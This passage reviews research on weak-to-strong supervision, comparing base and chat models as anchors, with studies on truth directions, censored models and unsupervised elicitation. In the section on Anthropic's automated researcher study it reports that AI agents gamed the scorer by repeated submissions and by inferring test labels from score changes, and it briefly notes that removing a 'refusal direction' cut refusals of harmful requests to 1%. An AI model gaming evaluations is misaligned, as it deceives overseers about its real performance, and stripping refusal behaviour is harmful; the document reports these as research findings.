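Activations can provide evidence about belief that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with Meta's Instruct version and with the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which started from the same base. They gave each model simple statements, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India", and recorded its activations *h* at the last token in one layer. The truth direction is the difference between two averages:

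*t* = average *h* for true statements − average *h* for false statements

To classify a new statement, they multiplied its activations by *t*, added up the products and converted the total into a probability. They computed the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. If post-training had changed how the model represents truth, the base model's direction should have worked badly in the Instruct model. It worked about as well as the Instruct model's own:

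| Test statements | Base model, own direction | Instruct model, own direction | Instruct model, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

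The base direction also transferred to the SFT checkpoint and, in a second model family, from the Mistral 7B base model to its Instruct version. Adding the direction to a model's activations pushed its answer toward "TRUE", and subtracting it pushed the answer toward "FALSE". The base model's direction shifted the Instruct model's answers about as much as the Instruct model's own direction did. These interventions show that the direction influences the answer, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

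The method can also detect changes. Du and colleagues computed a "refusal direction" from harmful and harmless requests. Removing the Instruct model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. Post-training had changed how the model represents refusal much more than how it represents simple truths.

In another test, researchers copied activations from one model into a second model while the second judged whether a statement was true. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained models, but activations from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to have kept the base model's representations of facts and added new ones, so a student that starts from a chat model should inherit both.

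The truth direction reflects more than what the model says, but it may not track truth. The test statements were simple and uncontested, so a direction that tracks what people accept would have scored just as well. ARC's direct translator, which reports what the model believes, and its human simulator, which reports what a human would believe, would also agree on all of them. A belief shaped to please evaluators would show up only on claims that people tend to misjudge.

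The study also does not isolate preference tuning, because the Instruct model had been through every stage of Meta's post-training and the SFT checkpoint came from a different pipeline. Du and colleagues left a Mistral SFT checkpoint out of the truth-direction results because it did no better than random guessing, so the finding covers only models that still did well on these statements. A better test would compare an SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint trained from it, using claims that raters often get wrong.

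### Censored models that recognise their own false answers

Political censorship can make a model's usual answer clearly differ from the truth. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Both models often gave false answers but sometimes correct ones. Another AI model scored each response from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness and checked it against a list of established facts.

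The researchers then dropped the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and had the models continue plain text instead. Honesty scores rose and false claims became less common. The method also worked on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model:

| Model | Honesty score, usual format | Honesty score, no template | Responses with a false claim, usual format | Responses with a false claim, no template |
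|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 62.9 | 36.6% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 34.8 | 45.4% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 82.6 | 37.6% | 5.6% |

The prompt without the template also described a conversation with a censored Chinese AI, included an evasive reply from it, and then asked for the reply of an "Unbiased AI". Some of the improvement may come from this new character. DeepSeek-R1's score also rose to 76.9 with the template in place, when 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers came before the real question.

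Fine-tuning gives better evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. Casademunt and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored topics. Across ten responses per question, the share of established facts that it gave correctly rose from 26% to 73%. The model could not have learned those facts from the training data. Even training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, made its answers more truthful, but training on Alpaca's questions with responses written by a DeepSeek model made them less truthful. A student that starts from a chat model might therefore recover suppressed knowledge during fine-tuning, depending on the labels it is trained on.

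The models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When the researchers presented a response as another model's work, Qwen3-32B distinguished truthful responses from untruthful ones with a balanced accuracy of 86.3%, where guessing would score 50%. The uncensored GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8%. When they asked Qwen3-32B whether its own last response had contained errors, its score fell to 75.3%. The smaller model's score fell from 83.2% to 34.4%, because it admitted errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly found that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own.

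These classifications are outputs, but a probe for falsehood on the models' activations also worked, with balanced accuracies of 71.3% and 82.7%. Its training examples differed only in whether an instruction asked for accurate or false information, so it may partly detect the instruction rather than falsehood. Still, the probe and the fine-tuning result are good evidence that censorship had not erased the models' knowledge.

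This is weaker evidence about preference tuning in general. Censorship training deliberately teaches a model to say false things about a narrow set of topics, which the model can learn as an exception. Raters' honest mistakes are scattered across many subjects, with no shared topic to mark them, so a model may more easily come to believe them than keep them separate from what it knows. Casademunt and colleagues also favoured questions that sometimes drew correct answers, so their results can't show how often training erases knowledge completely.

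The researchers considered testing a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but left it out because it gave false answers much less often than R1 itself. They suggest this may be because the Llama model was uncensored before that training. If so, its starting weights kept it from learning R1's censorship. Another possible explanation is that the outputs it trained on contained little about the censored topics.

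### Using a chat anchor whose knowledge survives

A developer could remove users' opinions from the anchor's copy of a prompt, and could also rewrite that copy to present a claim as someone else's and ask whether it is true. As long as the student chooses among the same answers, the KL penalty would pull it toward the anchor's judgment of the claim rather than what the anchor would normally say about the subject. The Qwen3-32B results suggest that this could avoid some suppressed answers. It would not help if preference tuning had also changed the anchor's judgment of other people's claims.

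Interpolating the student's weights with the chat model's would mix in both the parameters that hold the chat model's knowledge and those that turn that knowledge into approved statements. So even a chat model with accurate beliefs could move the student's answers toward what people approve of.

Starting weights look safer, especially if the developer replaces the output layer, as Burns and colleagues did for their classification tasks. But fine-tuning on weak labels may not use the truth features that survive preference tuning. That tuning trains a model to predict approval, which could make approval easier for fine-tuning to pick up than truth, particularly if the weak labels repeat the raters' mistakes. Base models have some of this risk too. Comparing the two requires training students from both starting points on the same weak labels, which none of these four studies did.

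## Experiments that train students on weak labels

No published experiment appears to have trained students on the same weak labels while changing only whether the anchor was a base model or its chat version. Most weak-label experiments have used only base students. They show how much a base student can outperform its supervisor without a penalty for moving away from its starting model, and some also test whether it helps to train the student partly toward its own predictions.

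### Plain fine-tuning of base students

Burns and colleagues tested their GPT-4-family base models on 22 language datasets with yes-or-no answers, on chess puzzles, and on the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels gave very different results on the three:

| Task | Typical PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | About 0.5 for GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor | PGR rises |
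| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modelling with a wide gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language datasets. This isn't a usable method, because finding that point requires true labels, but it shows that further training caused a loss that an anchor might prevent.

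Larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models. In early tests with artificial errors, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate. The language results may therefore overstate how well students would generalise from human supervisors, whose mistakes a model trained on human text could imitate more easily.

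Fine-tuning on weak labels can also make the true labels easier to read from a student's activations, even when the student copies the weak labels' mistakes in its answers. On a subset of the language datasets, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the base model's activations reached 72% accuracy. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on true labels.

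### The confidence loss

To reduce imitation, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for agreeing with itself:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy. The rounded answer is 1 if the student's current probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Half of each batch falls above the threshold by design, which suits datasets with equal numbers of true and false statements. The weight α on the student's own answers starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student therefore starts learning the task from the weak labels before its own answers contribute much to the loss.

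The formula is equivalent to training on a blended target, (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded answer. Suppose a true claim has a weak label of 0.3, the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.75. A student that gives the claim 0.6 trains toward 0.825, while one that gives it 0.4 trains toward 0.075. The loss reinforces the student's current answer, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor.

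On the language datasets, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, and students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Small students did slightly worse with the loss, and on a few datasets it didn't help or did harm.

The confidence loss produced the strongest result in favour of holding a student to what it already knows, although it uses the student's own predictions, which change during training, as the reference rather than the base model. Burns and colleagues also tried targets proportional to the product of the weak and student probabilities, which beat plain training on two datasets but did worse than the confidence loss. Using a geometric mean instead brought no improvement.

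Theory offers a reason for the last result. The geometric mean is the log-odds average for λ = 0.5, with the student's current prediction in place of a fixed anchor's:

logit target = 0.5 logit *q* + 0.5 logit *p*

The student matches this target only when *p* = *q*. If it can set each answer separately, it still ends up copying the weak label, but more slowly. A frozen base model would keep pulling the student in the same direction however far it had moved. Rounding the student's predictions gives the confidence loss some of this resistance to the weak label, because a student at 0.51 gets the same rounded target as one at 0.99.

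### Weight decay, dropout and LoRA

Burns and colleagues also tried general methods for keeping a model from fitting its labels too closely. They found no significant improvement from stronger weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights toward zero, or from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. LoRA did not help either, at any rank they tried (the rank limits how complex a change the added weights can make). They describe these experiments as preliminary and did not tune every method fully.

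The failures provide limited evidence about anchors, because weight decay pulls the student toward zero rather than toward the base model, and dropout has no reference model. LoRA is closer to an anchor, since it restricts how the student can depart from its starting weights, so its failure counts somewhat against anchoring. The paper's list of methods doesn't include a KL penalty toward the starting model or averaging the student's weights with the starting model's.

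Burns and colleagues note in a footnote that their students were bad at imitating weak labels, and that regularization could matter more for students that can fit those labels well. One example would be a student that predicts people's opinions accurately and trains on people's labels.

### When the true label is a preference

The reward-modelling result is hard to interpret because its "true" label is the response that a human labeller preferred. The ceiling model trains on these preferences, and PGR measures how well a student predicts them.

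Suppose labellers chose the factually worse response in 20 of 100 test pairs. A student that always picked the factually better response would score 80%, while one that predicted the labellers perfectly would score 100%, because the benchmark treats the labellers' choices as correct even when they are mistaken. A PGR of 0.1 shows that the students learned to predict preferences poorly from weak labels, but PGR here cannot distinguish a student that judges factual accuracy from one that predicts approval. A base anchor could therefore score worse on this test because it reproduced fewer of the labellers' mistakes.

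### The EleutherAI replication

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising a pretrained Llama 3 8B. They started with 25 language datasets and set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor.

They then tried to make the student rely more on what it had learned in pretraining, with mostly negative results:

- **Relabelling by the student.** The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
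- **Probes.** EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the pretrained model's activations and the weak labels. They used these probes to make predictions directly, to discard the 10% of examples where probe and label disagreed most, or to write new labels. All three uses did poorly compared with plain training, although probes sometimes won on individual datasets.
- **Other losses.** Neither an entropy penalty nor training only on examples where the student was unsure was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

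The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). If the two losses were equally good, the confidence loss would do better on at least 16 datasets only about 1% of the time. Some of its losses on the other five datasets must therefore have been large. Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at this model size.

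EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. If so, a better anchor could add little. EleutherAI's probes only partly test anchoring, though, because they were trained on the weak labels and could pick up the same errors. A frozen base model's answers would not contain errors learned from those labels.

### Comparing the student with itself before training

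PGR measures a student against its supervisor, so it can be high even when the weak labels taught the student almost nothing. An experiment by Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, makes this easy to see. An OLMo2-1B teacher labelled questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks for a pretrained OLMo2-13B student. Their own measure, recovery, starts from the student's accuracy before training instead of the teacher's. The PGR column here applies the usual formula to their accuracies:

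| Model | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | – | 0 |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Student, plain weak labels | 74.7% | 12.2% | 0.83 |
| Student, filtered weak labels | 80.9% | 95.9% | 0.99 |
| Student, true labels | 81.2% | 100% | 1 |

Plain training has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.83, but the student would have scored 0.81 without it. An anchor strong enough to prevent all learning would look successful by this measure, so any test of an anchor should report how well the anchor does on its own.

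Fine-tuning on weak labels can make a base model worse. In the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, students fine-tuned on labels from very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same base model without fine-tuning. In those cases, staying closer to the starting model would have helped.

A small network selects the filtered labels in the table. It uses the teacher's activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is correct, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained this network on MMLU questions with known answers, then applied it to the other benchmarks. Training on the filtered labels nearly matched training on true labels, with no anchor. But the method needs a related task whose answers people can check, and the network became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice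 questions to chess.

### Methods found by AI agents

In Anthropic's automated researcher study, AI agents looked for better ways to train a base student on weak labels. Wen and colleagues used a chat model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They chose this pair because the models differed greatly in ability and were both cheap to train. They did not test a chat model as the student.

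The main task was to predict which of two chat responses a dataset marks as preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues do not say which method produced the 0.97. The best one they describe reached 0.93, and it works in four steps:

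1. Search the base model's activations for a direction that gives consistent verdicts when the two responses swap places. This needs no labels, but it leaves open which end of the direction means "better". The weak labels settle that by majority.
2. Give each training example a high weight if this direction and the weak label agree, and a very low one if they disagree. Sample the training data by weight and train the student on it for one pass, using the weak labels as targets.
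3. Make small random changes to the student's LoRA weights and move toward the changes that make its answers on unlabelled examples more confident and more consistent.
4. Repeat all this with 16 random seeds and average the resulting predictions, leaving out extreme values.

The score in step 3 is (1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)|) × |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the student's probability that the response shown first is better and *p*′ is its probability that the new first response is better after the two swap places. With *p* = 0.9 and *p*′ = 0.15, the score is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first scores 0.16.

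This method uses the base model's activations to choose which labels to trust, but no penalty keeps the student near the base model afterwards. Step 3 also rewards confident and consistent answers whether or not they are true, so it relies on the earlier steps to make the student mostly right.

The agents' label-correcting method, which uses a frozen base model as a prior, reached 0.78. The base model has a smaller role after the first round, when the student's own predictions help to revise the labels. Another method, which used no frozen model, reached 0.68 by training first on the supervisor's most confident labels and then on all the labels at a lower learning rate. Most of the improvement over the human-tuned methods was therefore possible without an anchor.

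These scores are probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct test labels from the change in score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the researchers disqualified the hacks they detected.

Results on new datasets are more informative. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on judging mathematics and code, where the true labels record correctness rather than preference. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic, the agents' most effective method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned result was about half as high. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and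 colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code. An anchor has the same limitation, since it can correct weak labels only on subjects where its own answers are reasonably good.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain of 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial may therefore provide no evidence of how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would perform on a production model.

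### Students gain less when they share their supervisor's errors

The theory predicts that an anchor helps less when its errors overlap with the supervisor's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) provides some support. It measured how similar each student was to its supervisor before training, using a score for how much the two models agreed beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained less from weak labels when they were more similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

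The smaller figure is fairer but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. The study also compared existing models and tasks rather than varying one model's similarity to its supervisor, so it does not prove that similarity caused the smaller gains.

On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training on weak labels and 86.3% after training on true labels. Their supervisors scored 79.2%. When the supervisor was wrong and a student trained on true labels was right, the weakly trained student answered correctly 71.9% of the time. When the supervisor was right and the student trained on true labels was wrong, the weakly trained student answered correctly 42.2% of the time. The weak labels evidently contained some knowledge that the students lacked, and an anchor that constrained a student too strongly would keep it from learning this.

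The paper also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. An instruction-tuned anchor may therefore share more errors with an instruction-tuned supervisor than a base anchor would. However, the paper compared models of similar accuracy and did not include human supervisors.

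### Why the available studies cannot be set side by side

Experiments with chat students exist, but they differ from those with base students in too many ways for a fair comparison. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct supervised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Plain fine-tuning lowered the student's average score on alignment benchmarks from 35.2 to 23.4, close to the supervisor's 22.8. A Llama chat student fell from 26.5 to 14.1, below its supervisor's 21.8. (The paper uses the label "Base" for the chat models before this extra training.)

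These results are limited evidence that chat models make bad students, because the chat students imitated whole responses, while most base students learned to choose between two labels. A chat model has also already been trained to write good responses, so imitating a weaker writer can easily make its responses worse, whereas a base student would have less of that skill to lose.

Set-ups vary even among the studies without chat students. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, follows Burns and colleagues' evaluation but changes the labels. It separates questions the student seems able to answer from the others, for which it uses smoothed weak labels.

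| Study | Weak supervisor | Student | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Small GPT-4-family base models | Larger base models from the same family | Classification, chess, reward modelling |
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Llama 3 8B | Classification |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Qwen3-4B-Base | Judging chat responses, mathematics and code |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Mostly small OLMo2 and Qwen3 models | Mostly larger models from the same families | Multiple-choice questions, mathematics, chess |
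| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-14B | Classification |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 chat models | Larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 chat models | Writing responses |

Two experiments changed a student's starting checkpoint within a single model family. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared hundreds of checkpoints, all from pretraining. In the other experiment, Burns and colleagues gave some students extra text-prediction training on the reward-modelling conversations, which raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. When they also stopped training on the weak labels at the best moment, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4.

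That result somewhat supports starting from an SFT checkpoint, since those students, like an SFT checkpoint, had learned what conversations with an assistant look like. But an SFT checkpoint is trained on good responses, while these students were trained on every response, including those people had ranked worst. Some responses came from people or stronger models, so the extra text may also have taught the students something the weak supervisor could not.

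The extra training improved the ceiling too, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same training before calculating PGR. A comparison of base and chat students would need the same correction. Even then, PGR alone could be misleading. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%. A base student reaches 78% with a ceiling of 84%, and a chat student reaches 80% with a ceiling of 88%. The base student has the higher PGR, 0.57 against 0.56, but the chat student gives more correct answers.

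A direct test could use the released Olmo 3 checkpoints in two experiments, with the weak labels, task and training settings fixed. In the first, researchers could start students from the base, SFT and chat checkpoints. In the second, they could start all students from the same weights and use each checkpoint in turn as the KL reference. The test questions would need known answers and should include some that human raters often get wrong.

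## Experiments that fine-tune base models on their own labels

Some researchers have removed the weak supervisor, an approach they call unsupervised elicitation. A base model labels a set of questions, and the researchers then fine-tune a copy of it on those labels. Whatever the trained model gets right must come from pretraining or from the rules the researchers imposed on the labels, so these experiments show how well a base anchor can already judge answers.

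### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) introduced the best-known method, internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the base model. The coherence theory of Qiu and colleagues covers ICM and other methods.

Each example is a claim followed by "I think this claim is", and the label is "True" or "False". The main part of the score is mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and reads the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

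*P*(*D*) = sum over *i* of log *P*(label *i* | claim *i*, all other labelled claims)

If the model gives each of three labels a probability of 0.9 based on the other two, the natural logs of those probabilities sum to −0.32. If it can only guess, giving each label a probability of 0.5, the sum is −2.08.

Calling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict. To prevent this, the score subtracts *I*(*D*), the number of times that labels break a simple logical rule. Two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be right, for example, and response A cannot be both better and worse than response B. The full score is

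*U*(*D*) = α × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

with α usually set to 50. The rules alone cannot tell true from false. Wen and colleagues give the example of four claims, which say that honesty is more harmless than lying, that correct code is more harmless than cheating on tests, and the reverse of each. Flipping all four labels breaks no rule. Only the base model's own idea of harmlessness favours the labelling in which honesty wins.

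Nobody could check every possible labelling of 2,000 claims, so ICM builds one step by step:

1. Label a few examples (usually eight) at random.
2. Draw another example and give it the label that the base model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two and keep the one with the highest score. This can overturn the old label.
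4. Calculate the change in the score, Δ. If it is positive, keep the new labels. Otherwise, keep them with probability exp(Δ/*T*), where *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the examples have labels, then fine-tune the base model on them.

The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step and about a 1% chance after 2,560 steps, so it can explore early and becomes stricter later. It can also revisit old labels. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

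Here the base model supplies both the labels and the student's starting weights, which are two of the anchor's roles. Wen and colleagues do not describe a KL penalty toward the base model.

### Results on misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, with 2,048 to 2,560 training examples per task. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether proposed answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions are correct. In GSM8K verification, it judges whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. In the Alpaca task, it judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, and the majority view of four people is treated as the correct answer.

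| Task and model | Base model, prompt only | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on the dataset's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 70B | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K verification, 8B | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Alpaca, 70B | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

On the first two tasks, the model's own labels were nearly as good for training as the correct ones. On Alpaca they were better than the dataset's labels, each of which came from a single person.

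Another task was to identify which of two blog posts had a male author. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test pairs, while ICM reached 80%, about the same as a model given correct labels. Human labels for this task would therefore have been much less accurate than the base model's.

### Is the comparison with chat models fair?

The elicited base models also beat Meta's official Llama chat models on all three benchmarks, by what Wen and colleagues call a large margin. But the chat models were only prompted, without worked examples, while the base models had trained on thousands of similar questions that they had labelled themselves. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the starting checkpoint from the effect of extra training on the task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's blog, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, to their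 knowledge, the chat model had not trained directly on these tasks. A fair test would also run ICM on the chat model, but they do not report one.

The comparison with GPT-4o, a chat model, is fairer in one respect, because both students started from the same Llama base model and only the source of the labels differed. GPT-4o labelled each example ten times, and the majority answer became the label. Students trained on these labels did worse on all three tasks, although only by two or three points on GSM8K and Alpaca. However, GPT-4o labelled the examples without the help of consistency rules.

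On TruthfulQA, those rules gave away part of the answer. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, explain that the rule grouped the answers to each question by their true labels, so answers in the same group had to receive the same label. For example, one group contains London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host its national government, so a model that recognises London as wrong must reject the other three too. This weakens the result that matters most for choosing an anchor, because TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, where the truth differs from what many people would say. The leak probably does not explain the whole result, though, since ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA when Wen and colleagues removed the rules.

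*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four open models on 2,024 everyday moral judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With a prompt alone, the chat models did better than the base models, by about 8 percentage points for the two Llama models. Giving the chat models many worked examples improved them only slightly. ICM labelled at least 81% of the judgments correctly with every base model, and base models trained on these labels roughly matched chat models trained on human labels.

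The base models reached the same level without human labels, which is encouraging. But the two groups differed in both starting checkpoint and labels, so the experiment cannot show which checkpoint learns better from the same labels.

### Near chance before elicitation

The prompt-only results weaken the case for using a base model as a KL target. Wen and colleagues used a prompt that Anthropic had optimised to make base models behave like assistants, but the accuracies were only 48%, 50% and 60%.

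Suppose an anchor gives every claim a probability of 0.5, and a true claim has a weak label of 0.2. With λ = 0.75, the student's probability for that claim ends at 0.425 under forward KL and about 0.41 under reverse KL. No value of λ below 1 can move the student across 0.5, so the penalty makes the student less confident without correcting any mistakes.

A base model can also score near chance even when its probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question a 0.7 probability of being true and a wrong answer 0.6. It labels both true, so half its labels are correct, although it ranks the right answer higher. ICM can use this ranking because its rules allow only one of the answers to be true. A KL penalty mostly passes the bias toward "true" on to the student. At λ = 0.75 under forward KL, the anchor adds only 0.075 to the gap between the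 student's predictions for the two answers.

Shrivastava and colleagues found evidence of such hidden rankings. They took the base model's prompt-only predictions, changed them only where they were inconsistent, and trained the model on the resulting labels. This almost matched training on correct labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, but not on TruthfulQA.

The prompt also caused some of the low scores. It ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing the space helped a little, and adding worked examples helped much more, even with random labels. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, one example with a random label did almost as well as examples with correct labels. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what the task was and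 how to answer.

Base models score well above chance on some tasks, as their MMLU results showed. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the base model was about 75% accurate with a prompt alone, compared with about 65% in the original experiment and about 78% with correctly labelled examples. The base model was thus much more accurate than the human judges before any fine-tuning, and could have been a useful KL target for a student that the judges supervised.

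Wen and colleagues also cite the near-chance scores as evidence that the Llama models had not memorised the benchmarks during pretraining. This is weak evidence, because their own results show that a base model can score near chance on questions it is able to answer. They also point out that they had changed the format of the questions and that Claude 4 Sonnet was not pretrained on the data for their assistant experiment.

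### An assistant trained without human labels

In that experiment, Wen and colleagues used the Claude 4 Sonnet base model to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The conversations were too long to fit thousands of examples into one prompt, so they changed how ICM measures mutual predictability. They divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the part left out. They then trained a reward model on the final labels and used it for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

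Wen and colleagues trained a second assistant in the same way, but with the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where they suspect the human labels were especially good. It also learned faster, including 2.5 times as fast on chat.

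The scores came from a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. If that model was trained on human preferences, as reward models usually are, the comparison measures approval more than correctness. It shows that a base model can already predict much of what people like in an assistant. This is a mixed result for an anchor that is supposed to be free of evaluator-pleasing beliefs.

Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models themselves on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the reward model trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM scored higher than the one trained on 512 pairs labelled by people, but lower on average than the one trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by people. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, the model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% accuracy, while most of the others scored close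 to chance.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported a clearer advantage with a weaker model. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of its comparisons with a version trained on human labels, and its reward model scored 75.0%, compared with 72.2% for the one trained on human labels. The later results suggest that good human labels can still teach a stronger base model something.

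### Simpler methods and larger training sets

Much of ICM's success may not depend on its elaborate search. Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples, uses these as worked examples for labelling others, and repeats the process. They measured how much of the gap each method closed between the untrained base model and the same model with correct labels:

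| Method | With worked examples in the prompt | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency rules | 83–100% | 91–99% |

These methods do not optimise mutual predictability directly, although bootstrapping may increase it. In a forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who had mentored follow-up work also expressed growing doubt that mutual predictability was responsible for the results.

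Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM too. With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. A developer without correct labels would not know when to stop. However, a co-author of the original paper replicated its main findings with separate code and a different base model, and Alizadeh and colleagues obtained good results with four base models, two of which the original paper had not tested. The evidence that base models hold this knowledge is stronger than the evidence that ICM extracts it reliably.

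All these results come from small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 more points. The self-labelling methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. They did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that a large set of correct labels adds new knowledge to the model, while self-labelling can only draw out knowledge already in it. The same limit applies when a base model is the anchor.

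### Coherent labels can describe an opinion

Wen and colleagues built one task that ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and labeled that poem the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the base model had learned about good poems would lead it to this rule. ICM is therefore unlikely to recover an evaluator's private tastes, but it could recover opinions that appear throughout the pretraining text.

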